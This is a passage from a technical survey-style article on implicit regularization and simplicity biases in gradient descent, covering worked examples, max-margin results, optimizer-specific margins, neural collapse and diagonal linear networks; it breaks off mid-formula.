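# Implicit regularization and simplicity biases of gradient-based training

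## What implicit bias means, and the search for it

Implicit bias, or implicit regularization, is the preference of a training procedure for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. It arises without a penalty term in the loss. Interest in the topic grew out of a puzzle about neural networks. A modern network usually has far more adjustable numbers than training examples, so many different networks would fit the training data perfectly, including many that fail on new data. Yet training tends to find networks that do well on new data. A common explanation is that gradient-based training favours "simple" solutions, but "simple" means different things in different results, and much of the research aims to make it precise.

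### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Training starts from some setting of the weights, often a random one, and changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired outputs on the training examples. Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

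θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit as the step size goes to zero, in which the weights change continuously according to dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Proofs are easier under gradient flow because some quantities that change slightly with finite steps stay exactly constant.

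A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, and it is overparameterized when it has enough parameters that many different settings of them interpolate. The survey by Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, separates two questions: why gradient descent finds an interpolating solution at all, and why the solution it finds generalizes, meaning it also does well on new data. Implicit bias concerns the second question.

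### An example with two weights

A model that outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2 is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5. The squared error is (w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², which is zero for all weights on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). All of these solutions interpolate the example, so the training data gives no basis for deciding which is better. But they can give different outputs on other inputs. On the input (1, 0), the weights (5, 0) give 5 and the weights (1, 2) give 1.

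Let r = w1 + 2·w2 − 5 be the current error. The gradient is 2r·(1, 2), so every update is a multiple of (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, each step halves the error. From (0, 0), the weights move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and converge to (1, 2). From (2, −1), where the error is also −5, the same updates move the weights to (2.5, 0), then to (2.75, 0.5), and they converge to (3, 1).

The direction at right angles to (1, 2) is (2, −1), and 2·w1 − w2 measures how far the weights extend along it. Adding c·(1, 2) to the weights changes this quantity by 2c − 2c = 0, so it keeps its starting value of 0 in the first run and 5 in the second throughout training. Together with w1 + 2·w2 = 5, that value determines the end point.

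The same split shows why (1, 2) is the shortest solution. All points on the line have the same component along (1, 2), of length √5. Any component along (2, −1) adds to the length by Pythagoras's theorem, and (1, 2) has none. The solution (3, 1) is longer, at √10, but it is the solution nearest to its starting point.

The two-weight result holds for linear models generally when there are fewer examples than weights, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in the directions those inputs span. Only one interpolating solution can be reached this way, and it is the one closest to the start in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The result covers squared error and any other loss that reaches its minimum only when the prediction equals the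 target. If training converges to zero loss, the step size and choice of batches don't change the end point, and neither does momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) when the weights start at zero. *Direction Matters* (2020) derives the same result by projection, showing that the part of the weights orthogonal to the data never changes and that leaving it unchanged minimizes the distance from the start. Starting at zero gives the least-norm solution, but so does starting anywhere in the span of the inputs, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out. For example, starting at (−3, −6) also leads to (1, 2).

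### Explicit regularization and inductive bias

Explicit regularization adds a penalty to the loss. In the example, ridge regression would minimize (w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² + λ(w1² + w2²). For λ = 1 the minimum is at about (0.83, 1.67), where the model outputs 4.17 instead of 5. The penalty makes the weights shorter but the fit worse, and the solution is the same from every starting point. Gradient descent on the squared error alone fits the data exactly, but it reaches the shortest solution only from suitable starting points. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches (1, 2), which is why people often describe gradient descent from zero as if it contained a hidden penalty.

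*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns this description into a measurement. It assumes that the trained weights minimize the loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum the gradients of the loss and the penalty sum to zero, so the penalty's gradient is the negative of the loss gradient. A variant compares each weight update with the loss gradient and attributes the discrepancy to the penalty. The method recovers known penalties, as well as the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for gradient descent stopped early. However, it can miss a preference among interpolating solutions. It would find no penalty in the two-weight example trained to convergence, because each update follows the loss gradient exactly and the final gradient is zero.

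Inductive bias is the widest of these notions. It covers everything, apart from the data, that makes a learner choose one function over another, including architecture, initialization and optimizer. In the example, the decision to fit a linear function is an inductive bias, and so is a ridge penalty if there is one. The implicit bias is that training arrives at (1, 2) rather than at another linear function that fits. Usage varies, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, keep "regularization" for methods that sacrifice fit and speak of an "implicit inductive bias" where training only chooses among functions that fit equally well.

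### Where a bias can come from

Implicit bias has four kinds of sources: the function's parametrization, the initial weights, the update rule, and noise or finite step sizes.

A change of units shows the effect of parametrization. Suppose someone records the second input in millimetres instead of centimetres, so the training input becomes (1, 20). The model can still express the same functions, but gradient descent from zero now ends at a multiple of (1, 20), which in the old units is about (0.01, 2.49) instead of (1, 2). The function that "least length" selects therefore depends on the parametrization. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) states the general point that the bias comes from the optimizer and the model together, never from the optimizer alone.

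The starting point already mattered in the linear example. In a neural network, the scale of the initial weights also matters because it helps determine whether training is lazy, meaning the weights barely move, or rich, meaning they move far enough to change the network's internal features.

Gunasekar and colleagues compare update rules using the same input (1, 2) and a target of 1. Mirror descent methods take gradient steps in transformed coordinates, and one version uses the logarithms of the weights. Started from (1, 1), ordinary gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2), while this version of mirror descent ends at (0.5, 0.25). Both points fit the target exactly. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent also ends at the solution nearest its start, but with distance measured by the method's Bregman divergence. They also find that this kind of description doesn't always hold, because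 some forms of momentum, and natural gradient descent with finite steps, end at points that depend on the step sizes.

Noise and finite steps can change quantities that gradient flow conserves. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, analyse a model in which each weight w is a product u·v. Many pairs (u, v) give the same w, and gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. An SGD step of size η multiplies this quantity by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the current batch's loss with respect to w. With small steps, the quantity shrinks as long as the batches produce nonzero slopes, and u and v approach equal size. Aladrah and colleagues further assume that this happens much more slowly than w changes, and derive a preference for values of w near zero. They then reverse the argument to construct a parametrization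 under which SGD favours weights of −1 and +1.

### The search since 2014

According to classical statistics, as a model grows, its error on new data should first fall and then rise as the model becomes able to fit chance patterns in the training data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, tested this on networks with one hidden layer. They trained the networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), using SGD and no explicit regularization. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet the test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond that size.

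Test error might have fallen with width because wider networks can represent the true rule more closely. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with 4 hidden units on MNIST, then relabelled every training and test image with that network's predictions. Four hidden units were now enough to represent the rule perfectly, but test error still fell with width. Randomizing 5 percent of the labels also produced no significant overfitting. These controls used only 2,000 training images, but they agree with the main result. Replacing SGD with conjugate gradient descent on the full data gave almost identical behavior, which makes batch noise an unlikely cause here.

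The authors concluded that optimization was leading to solutions of low complexity, by some measure they could not yet identify. They guessed that it was a norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. They argued from matrix factorization, where a network without nonlinear units computes the product of two matrices. Limiting the size of the two factors amounts to limiting the nuclear norm of the product (the sum of its singular values), and learning guarantees were already known for matrices of low nuclear norm.

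Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) sharpened the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the training labels with random ones. The table gives their results for a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

| Labels | Explicit regularizers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
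| True | none | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | none | 100% | 9.78% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The optimizer settings were the same for true and random labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels. A short construction in the same work shows that capacity is no obstacle, because a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions.

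The random-label result shows that the same training procedure can also reach functions that fit pure noise. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this rules out defending the classical theory by arguing that training reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network can express. An account of generalization has to consider which interpolating solution training selects on the data at hand.

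Zhang and colleagues also concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. Their results support this, though regularizers can help a lot. On ImageNet, turning off all regularizers lowered test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 percent, which is still far above the chance level of 0.1 percent.

They looked for a positive explanation in linear models and the least-norm solution. Using a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, they computed this solution directly on MNIST pixels and got a test error of 1.2 percent. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6 percent, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. This shows that a small norm is not enough to predict a small test error. Because the two norms belong to different representations of the images, the comparison doesn't show whether the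 least-norm solution is a good choice within either one.

The search for the right norm continued in matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) conjectured that gradient descent on two matrix factors finds the solution with minimum nuclear norm if the steps are small enough and the starting point is close enough to zero. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) raised doubts about this, and in 2020 Razin and Cohen proved that in some completion problems every norm grows without limit while the rank of the matrix approaches its minimum. Attention then shifted from the solution to the path gradient descent takes, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2021) records the resulting view that one must follow this path.

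Sterkenburg and colleagues raise an objection that applies to norms and most of their successors. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalization, but the researchers know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. An individual model's simplicity also depends on the chosen encoding or parametrization, as in the example above of changing centimetres to millimetres. Evidence that training favours low-norm solutions therefore doesn't establish that those solutions generalize on a given kind of data.

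### Measures of simplicity

A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that score low on a stated measure of complexity. Naming the measure is essential because researchers use "simplicity" for several different properties. *Neural Redshift* (2024), for example, groups low frequency, low polynomial order and compressibility under the term.

| Measure | A solution counts as simple when | What the measure applies to |
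|---|---|---|
| Margin | it gets every training example right by a wide, suitably normalized distance | a classifier together with its training data |
| Rank | its matrix has few nonzero singular values | a matrix or linear map |
| Norm | its weights are small, or small weights could express it (low representation cost) | a weight setting, or a function for a given architecture |
| Frequency | its output varies slowly as the input changes | a function of continuous inputs |
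| Degree | no product in its formula multiplies many inputs together | a function of bits |
| Description length | a short description specifies it | any object, in a fixed language |
| Sensitivity | few single-symbol changes to an input change the output | a function of strings of symbols |

A function can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. For example, the product of n bits coded as +1 or −1 has a very short description, but it has the highest possible degree, and changing any one bit changes the output. Still, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that several complexity measures correlate well with one another on functions from bits to a single bit.

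*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a 4-by-4 matrix completion problem in which minimizing rank and minimizing nuclear norm lead to different solutions. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a norm of 400, while a rank-1 solution has a norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization converges to the rank-1 solution.

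Measures of simplicity can also conflict in trained networks. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier, ResNet18, under 27 settings of the training options. They fitted polynomials to each network's outputs along straight lines between pairs of images, then scored the network by how much the fits relied on high powers. Networks with higher scores had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but networks with smaller weight norms also tended to have a larger gap.

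## Margin and last-layer geometry in classification

Gradient descent on squared error stops at a definite point, as in the two-weight example, but the usual classification losses have no such point. Let q be a number that is positive when the classifier gets an example right and grows with its confidence in the correct class. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−q)), and the simpler exponential loss is e^(−q). Both fall as q grows but never reach zero. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights doubles every q and lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weights forever. The predicted class depends only on the weights' direction, so the implicit bias is a preference among directions.

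### The maximum-margin direction

A linear classifier with two classes predicts the sign of w·x. To simplify the notation, multiply each training input by its label, +1 or −1. The classifier then gets example n right when w·x_n > 0, and its margin is the smallest value of w·x_n / ‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the classifier with the largest margin. Equivalently, it solves

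minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·x_n ≥ 1 for every n.

If ŵ is the solution, the largest margin is 1/‖ŵ‖. The examples that limit it, those with ŵ·x_n = 1, are the support vectors.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent finds this direction with no margin constraint in the loss. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning some w classifies every example correctly, and that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. The weights then follow

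w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The direction of w(t) therefore tends to that of ŵ. This holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size, whereas with squared error the starting point helps determine the end point.

For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is the sum of e^(−w·x_n) x_n over the examples. An example with w·x_n = 10 has a coefficient about 148 times as large as one with w·x_n = 15. These ratios increase as the weights grow, until the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient. The weights are their starting value plus the sum of all updates, and the starting value matters less as the sum grows. The direction of the weights therefore approaches a positive combination of the smallest-margin examples alone, which is the condition that identifies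 the SVM solution.

A case with two label-signed points, (2, 0) and (0, 1), has an exact solution. The exponential loss is e^(−2·w1) + e^(−w2), and gradient flow gives dw1/dt = 2e^(−2·w1) and dw2/dt = e^(−w2). Starting from zero,

w1 = ½·ln(1 + 4t) and w2 = ln(1 + t).

The SVM constraints are 2·w1 ≥ 1 and w2 ≥ 1, so ŵ = (½, 1) and the ratio w1/w2 should tend to ½.

| Time t | Training loss | w1/w2 | Margin |
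|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Between the second and third rows, the loss falls by a factor of about 10,000, but the ratio covers only two thirds of its remaining distance to ½. For large t the ratio is about ½ + 0.69/ln t, so it does not reach 0.51 until t ≈ 10^30. The general theorem gives the same rates, with the loss falling like 1/t and the error in the direction falling only like 1/ln t for almost every dataset.

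Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow drift explains why further training can still help after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
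| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. The theory explains this: a misclassified validation example has a negative margin, so its loss increases as the weight norm grows. A rising validation loss therefore doesn't by itself mean that the classifier is getting worse. The evidence that late training helps is weaker. Most of the fall in validation error comes before epoch 400, and the next 3,600 epochs reduce it by only 0.2 percentage points.

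Losses with polynomial tails don't lead to the maximum-margin direction. An intercept also changes the result slightly. If the classifier computes w·x + b, with b treated as the weight on a constant input of 1, gradient descent minimizes ‖w‖² + b² under the margin constraints, while the standard SVM minimizes only ‖w‖².

### Margins in homogeneous networks

The result also holds for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear units in between. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that, under the logistic loss, the direction of the product of the matrices converges to the same maximum-margin direction as a single layer.

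Nonlinear networks need a more general definition of margin. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^p for some fixed p. A network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), is homogeneous if it has no bias terms, and p is its number of layers. If f(θ; x) is the output for weights θ and input x, the normalized margin is the smallest value of y_n·f(θ; x_n) / ‖θ‖^p over the training examples, where y_n is the label of x_n. Dividing by ‖θ‖^p ensures that scaling up the weights doesn't change the margin.

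Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study training once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. They define a smoothed margin, ln(1/L(θ)) / ‖θ‖^p. For the exponential loss on N examples, this differs from the normalized margin by at most ln N / ‖θ‖^p, which vanishes as the weights grow. They prove that the smoothed margin never decreases under gradient flow by splitting the movement of the weights into growth in norm and change in direction. Growth in norm alone can't lower the smoothed margin, and any change in direction raises it.

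On MNIST, Lyu and Li found that the normalized margin grew slowly, as in the linear case. With a constant learning rate, a convolutional network's margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10^−800. The margin also grew in networks with bias terms, which the theorem doesn't cover. A larger normalized margin guarantees a larger distance from each training input to the decision boundary, provided the network's output doesn't change too steeply. But small input changes can still easily fool some max-margin networks.

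The smoothed margin rises, but it need not rise to the largest possible value. Lyu and Li show that any direction the weights approach is that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_n·f(θ; x_n) ≥ 1 for every n.

A KKT point is the constrained-optimization counterpart of a point where the gradient is zero. At a KKT point, the weight vector θ is a sum of the gradients of y_n·f(θ; x_n) with non-negative coefficients, and only examples that meet their constraint exactly have positive coefficients. Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of θ converges, and they give a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky's *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) later proved that the direction does converge for ordinary homogeneous networks, such as those built from ReLU units.

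For a linear classifier the margin problem is convex, so every KKT point is the global optimum. A network's margin problem is not convex, and a KKT point need not be optimal. Consider a model that computes u1·v1·x1 + u2·v2·x2, with the single training input (1, 2) and label +1. The weights u1 = v1 = 1 and u2 = v2 = 0 give an output of 1, and they form a KKT point because the gradient of the output there equals the weight vector. But the second coordinate of the input is twice as large as the first, so using it increases the output more for the same weight norm. Setting u2 = v2 = 0.1 adds 0.02 to the output and 0.01 to ½‖θ‖². Shrinking u1 and v1 equally until the output returns to 1 then reduces ½‖θ‖² by 0.02. The original weights are therefore not even a local optimum. Their normalized margin is ½, while using only the second coordinate gives 1.

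Gradient flow reaches that point only from special starting weights, such as u2 = v2 = 0. But Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found a similar failure with random starting weights. They construct a dataset on which gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network has a positive probability of converging to a KKT point that is not a local optimum. In their illustration, one hidden unit's weights grow without limit while another's stay constant, so the second unit's weights become negligible relative to the first's. A ReLU unit's weights stay constant if it outputs zero on every training example, because it then receives no gradient.

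Vardi and colleagues also show that the KKT point is a global optimum of the margin-maximization problem in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, it is a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every training example. The guarantee fails for convolutional networks, which share weights, and doesn't extend to deeper ReLU networks. Gradient descent is therefore proven to maximize the margin for linear classifiers, but for most networks it is proven only to converge to a KKT point.

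### The optimizer chooses the norm

The margins so far are divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, because gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Other optimizers correspond to other measures of length. If a step's length is the size of its largest coordinate, the fastest step moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks, does approximately this, because it divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient.

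With a single label-signed training point, (2, 1), gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (2, 1), while sign steps move them along (1, 1). If the weights are divided by their Euclidean norm, (2, 1) has the larger margin, 2.24 against 2.12. If they are divided by their largest coordinate instead, (1, 1) has the larger margin, 3 against 2.5. Both classifiers fit the training point, but they give opposite labels to the new input (1, −1.5).

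Muon, a newer optimizer used to train large language models, works on whole weight matrices. In its ideal form, it replaces every nonzero singular value of the averaged gradient matrix with 1. This gives the direction of steepest descent when step length is measured by the spectral norm, the largest singular value. If the training input is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent moves along that matrix, while ideal Muon moves along the identity matrix.

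Earlier theorems established these biases for linear classifiers. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend them to networks. They prove that Adam converges to the direction of a KKT point of the largest-coordinate margin problem, and that Muon does the same for the largest spectral norm among the layers. The conditions are restrictive:

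- The network must be homogeneous and smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones.
- The step size must decay at a suitable rate, and training uses the full gradient in the limit of small steps.
- The direction of the weights must converge, with a positive margin. Gronich and Vardi assume this, whereas for gradient descent it is a theorem.
- Adam must run without its stability constant, a small number that implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

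To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached 10^−8. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon reached the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a sign-based method reached the largest margins under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures size by the largest absolute coordinate. The pattern also appeared with ordinary ReLU units, even though the condition under which the proof would extend to them seemed to fail.

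Gradients shrink toward zero during this kind of training, so a fixed stability constant eventually dominates Adam's denominator. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number and so behaves like gradient descent. This is why earlier work that kept the constant found a Euclidean margin.

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) shows that something similar happens to Muon. To push the singular values of the gradient matrix G toward 1 without computing them exactly, practical Muon divides G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of all the entries) and ε is 10^−7 by default, and then applies a fixed polynomial five times. When ‖G‖ is much smaller than ε, the singular values are still tiny after the division, and the polynomial acts on them almost like multiplication by a constant, so the update is nearly a gradient descent step. Wu and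 colleagues prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, the accumulated differences from gradient descent steps stay bounded while the weights grow without limit. With a suitably small constant step size, practical Muon therefore converges to the Frobenius maximum-margin direction, as gradient descent does.

Removing ε doesn't restore the spectral margin. On the matrix with diagonal 2 and 1, the ratio between the solution's diagonal entries is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral solution. With ε = 0, Muon's standard polynomial gives a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by using a cubic polynomial instead and applying it a number of times that grows with the logarithm of training time.

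This loss of spectral bias can begin only at the very end of training, when gradients shrink to about the size of ε. In the experiments, a larger ε made it begin earlier. Training that stops with gradients well above 10^−7 doesn't reach that point, so the result doesn't establish which bias matters for large models in practice.

Ordinary SGD keeps the Euclidean bias of full gradient descent on separable data, but Li, Tang and Zou (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* that sign steps on small batches can fail to separate the data at all. Their counterexample has one example per class, for instance (1, −0.1) in class 1 and (0.1, −1) in class 2. The prediction depends only on d, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. With one example per batch, a sign step on the first example adds a multiple of (1, −1) to d, and a step on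 the second subtracts one. If d starts at zero, it is always a multiple of (1, −1), and every such d puts both examples in the same class. Full-batch sign descent combines the examples' gradients before taking signs, so its first step gives d the direction (1, 1), which separates the examples.

Momentum helps because it averages over batches before the sign step. For linear classifiers with several classes, Li and colleagues prove convergence to within 2(1 − β)·B(B² − 1)·R of the largest margin, where β is the momentum parameter, B is the number of batches per epoch and R bounds the size of the inputs. The largest margin can't exceed 2R, so with 10 batches the guarantee is informative only if β is above about 0.999. In experiments on 200 synthetic points in 10 batches, however, β = 0.99 was enough for a normalized form of SGD to approach the Euclidean maximum margin. Variance reduction, which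 corrects each batch gradient using an occasional full gradient, reaches the largest margin exactly for any batch size, although the proven rate is slower.

### Neural collapse

Margins also help explain a regular pattern in the last layer of trained classifiers. The layers before the last turn an image into a feature vector, and the last layer computes a score for each class from that vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured these features after the training error had effectively reached zero. They found four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

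- The features of all training examples in a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and form equal angles with one another.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns an example to the class whose mean is nearest to the example's features.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means tends to −1/(K − 1), which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The empirical finding is that the lengths of the centred means become equal, as do the angles between them. The value of the cosine then follows from algebra. When the classes are equally large, the centred means add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c,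 and setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K − 1).

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 convolutional networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, ranging from MNIST to ImageNet. They varied the learning rate and, for each combination of dataset and network, kept the model with the lowest final test error. Each class in a dataset had the same number of examples, and training ran for 300 or 350 epochs with cross-entropy, the multiclass version of the logistic loss. Training also used weight decay, an explicit penalty on the size of the weights, so these experiments alone can't show that collapse is an implicit bias.

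A simplified model suggests that the penalty isn't needed. It treats the last-layer features as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any feature vector for any image, and trains them together with the last layer. The model's scores are products of features and weights, so it is homogeneous and Lyu and Li's theorem applies. Gradient flow without a penalty leads to a KKT point of a margin problem, which minimizes the total squared size of features and weights while requiring the correct class's score to exceed every other by at least 1.

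Suppose each class has one example. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors, and let W be the last layer's weight matrix, so that column c of Z = WH contains the scores for the example of class c. For a given Z, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) is the nuclear norm of Z. The optimum is therefore the Z with the smallest nuclear norm that satisfies the margin constraints.

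Let S be the matrix with 1 − 1/K on the diagonal and −1/K elsewhere. In every column the correct score exceeds the others by exactly 1. S has K − 1 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0, so its nuclear norm is K − 1. No other choice has a smaller nuclear norm. Because S has no singular value above 1, the nuclear norm of any Z is at least the sum of the entrywise products of Z and S. Each column contributes to that sum the average, over all K classes, of the correct score minus the class's score. One of these K differences is zero and the others are at least 1, so each column contributes at least (K − 1)/K, and the K columns together contribute at least K − 1.

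The W and H that produce S with the smallest total squared norm are both equal to S, up to a rotation. Each column of S has squared length (K − 1)/K, and any two columns have inner product −1/K, so their cosine is −1/(K − 1). Because W and H are equal, the weights align with the class means. Since the means also have equal lengths, the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest mean. With several examples per class, the optimum gives all examples in a class the same features. In this one-layer model, collapse is the unique optimum and every other critical point is a saddle, a point from which some direction leads to a better solution.

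### How depth changes the geometry

The one-layer result does not hold when more layers follow the free features. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyse a model in which the scores are W_M···W_1·H, again without any penalty. They prove that collapse is no longer the best solution with two layers and at least six classes, or with three or more layers and at least four classes. Collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

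Collapse loses its advantage because it spreads each matrix's norm over K − 1 directions. If every matrix has Frobenius norm 1, each of its nonzero singular values is 1/√(K − 1), and multiplying many such matrices makes the scores very small. A solution that uses only r directions has larger singular values, which increase its scores by a factor of ((K − 1)/r)^(M/2). For ten classes, four layers and r = 2, the factor is about 20. The low-rank solution separates the classes by smaller angles, but its larger scores can still give it a larger margin. As the number of layers goes to infinity, the best solution within a restricted symmetric family places the class means evenly around a circle. With ten classes, neighbouring means would be 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees under collapse.

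Garrod and colleagues point to width to explain why collapse appears so often even if depth favours these alternatives. In deep models with small weights, larger singular values grow faster than smaller ones, which pushes training toward low rank. But in a very wide network with random initial weights, the scores initially move in the collapsed direction, with nearly equal singular values. The differences between these values may then stay small until the weights are large enough for collapse to be stable.

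Both effects also appear in tests on real networks. Garrod and colleagues attached fully connected ReLU layers to a ResNet-20 and trained the combined network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the effective rank of the average scores, a continuous measure of how many directions the scores use. With one added layer, it was close to K − 1, as collapse predicts. The effective rank fell as they added more layers and generally rose with width. Depth had a stronger effect on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

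Collapse is only loosely related to test accuracy. Papyan and colleagues found that test error and adversarial robustness improved as collapse progressed, but both happened as training continued, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. Among 45 MNIST networks, Garrod and colleagues found that lower effective rank generally went with worse test accuracy, though untrained networks can have high effective rank and still classify poorly.

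The free-feature model also shows why collapse can't guarantee accurate predictions on new images. The model leaves out the input images, so it predicts the same geometry for random labels as for true ones. Collapse describes only the features of training examples, so it doesn't ensure that a new image's features will be closer to the mean of the correct class than to any other class mean, which is what test accuracy depends on.

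## Initialization scale and parametrization

In the two-weight example with squared error, the starting points (0, 0) and (2, −1) led to different solutions, but they also computed different functions. In a network, starting points can lead to different solutions even when they compute the same function.

### The diagonal linear network

A diagonal linear network replaces each weight of a linear model with a difference of squares, w_i = u_i² − v_i². Every real number is such a difference, so the model can still represent exactly the linear functions. If every u_i and v_i starts at the same value α, w starts at zero for any α. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives which solution gradient flow on u and v reaches for each α.

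Let g_i be the slope of the loss with respect to w_i. By the chain rule, du_i/dt = −2u_i·g_i and dv_i/dt = 2v_i·g_i. The rest follows in four steps:

1. The product u_i·v_i never changes, because its rate of change is −2u_i·v_i·g_i + 2u_i·v_i·g_i = 0. It keeps its starting value, α².
2. The weight itself changes at the rate dw_i/dt = −4(u_i² + v_i²)·g_i.
3. Since (u_i² + v_i²)² = (u_i² − v_i²)² + 4u_i²v_i², the factor u_i² + v_i² equals √(w_i² + 4α⁴). Now u and v have dropped out, and dw_i/dt = −4√(w_i² + 4α⁴)·g_i.
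4. Dividing by the square root gives d/dt [arcsinh(w_i/(2α²))] = −4g_i, where arcsinh is the inverse of sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2.

The last line describes mirror flow, the small-step limit of mirror descent, in the transformed weights arcsinh(w_i/(2α²)). The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, as in any linear model, so the transformed weights end at such a sum too. If training reaches zero loss, this is exactly the condition for w to minimize, among all interpolating solutions, the potential

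Q(w) = Σ_i [w_i·arcsinh(w_i/(2α²)) − √(w_i² + 4α⁴) + 2α²],

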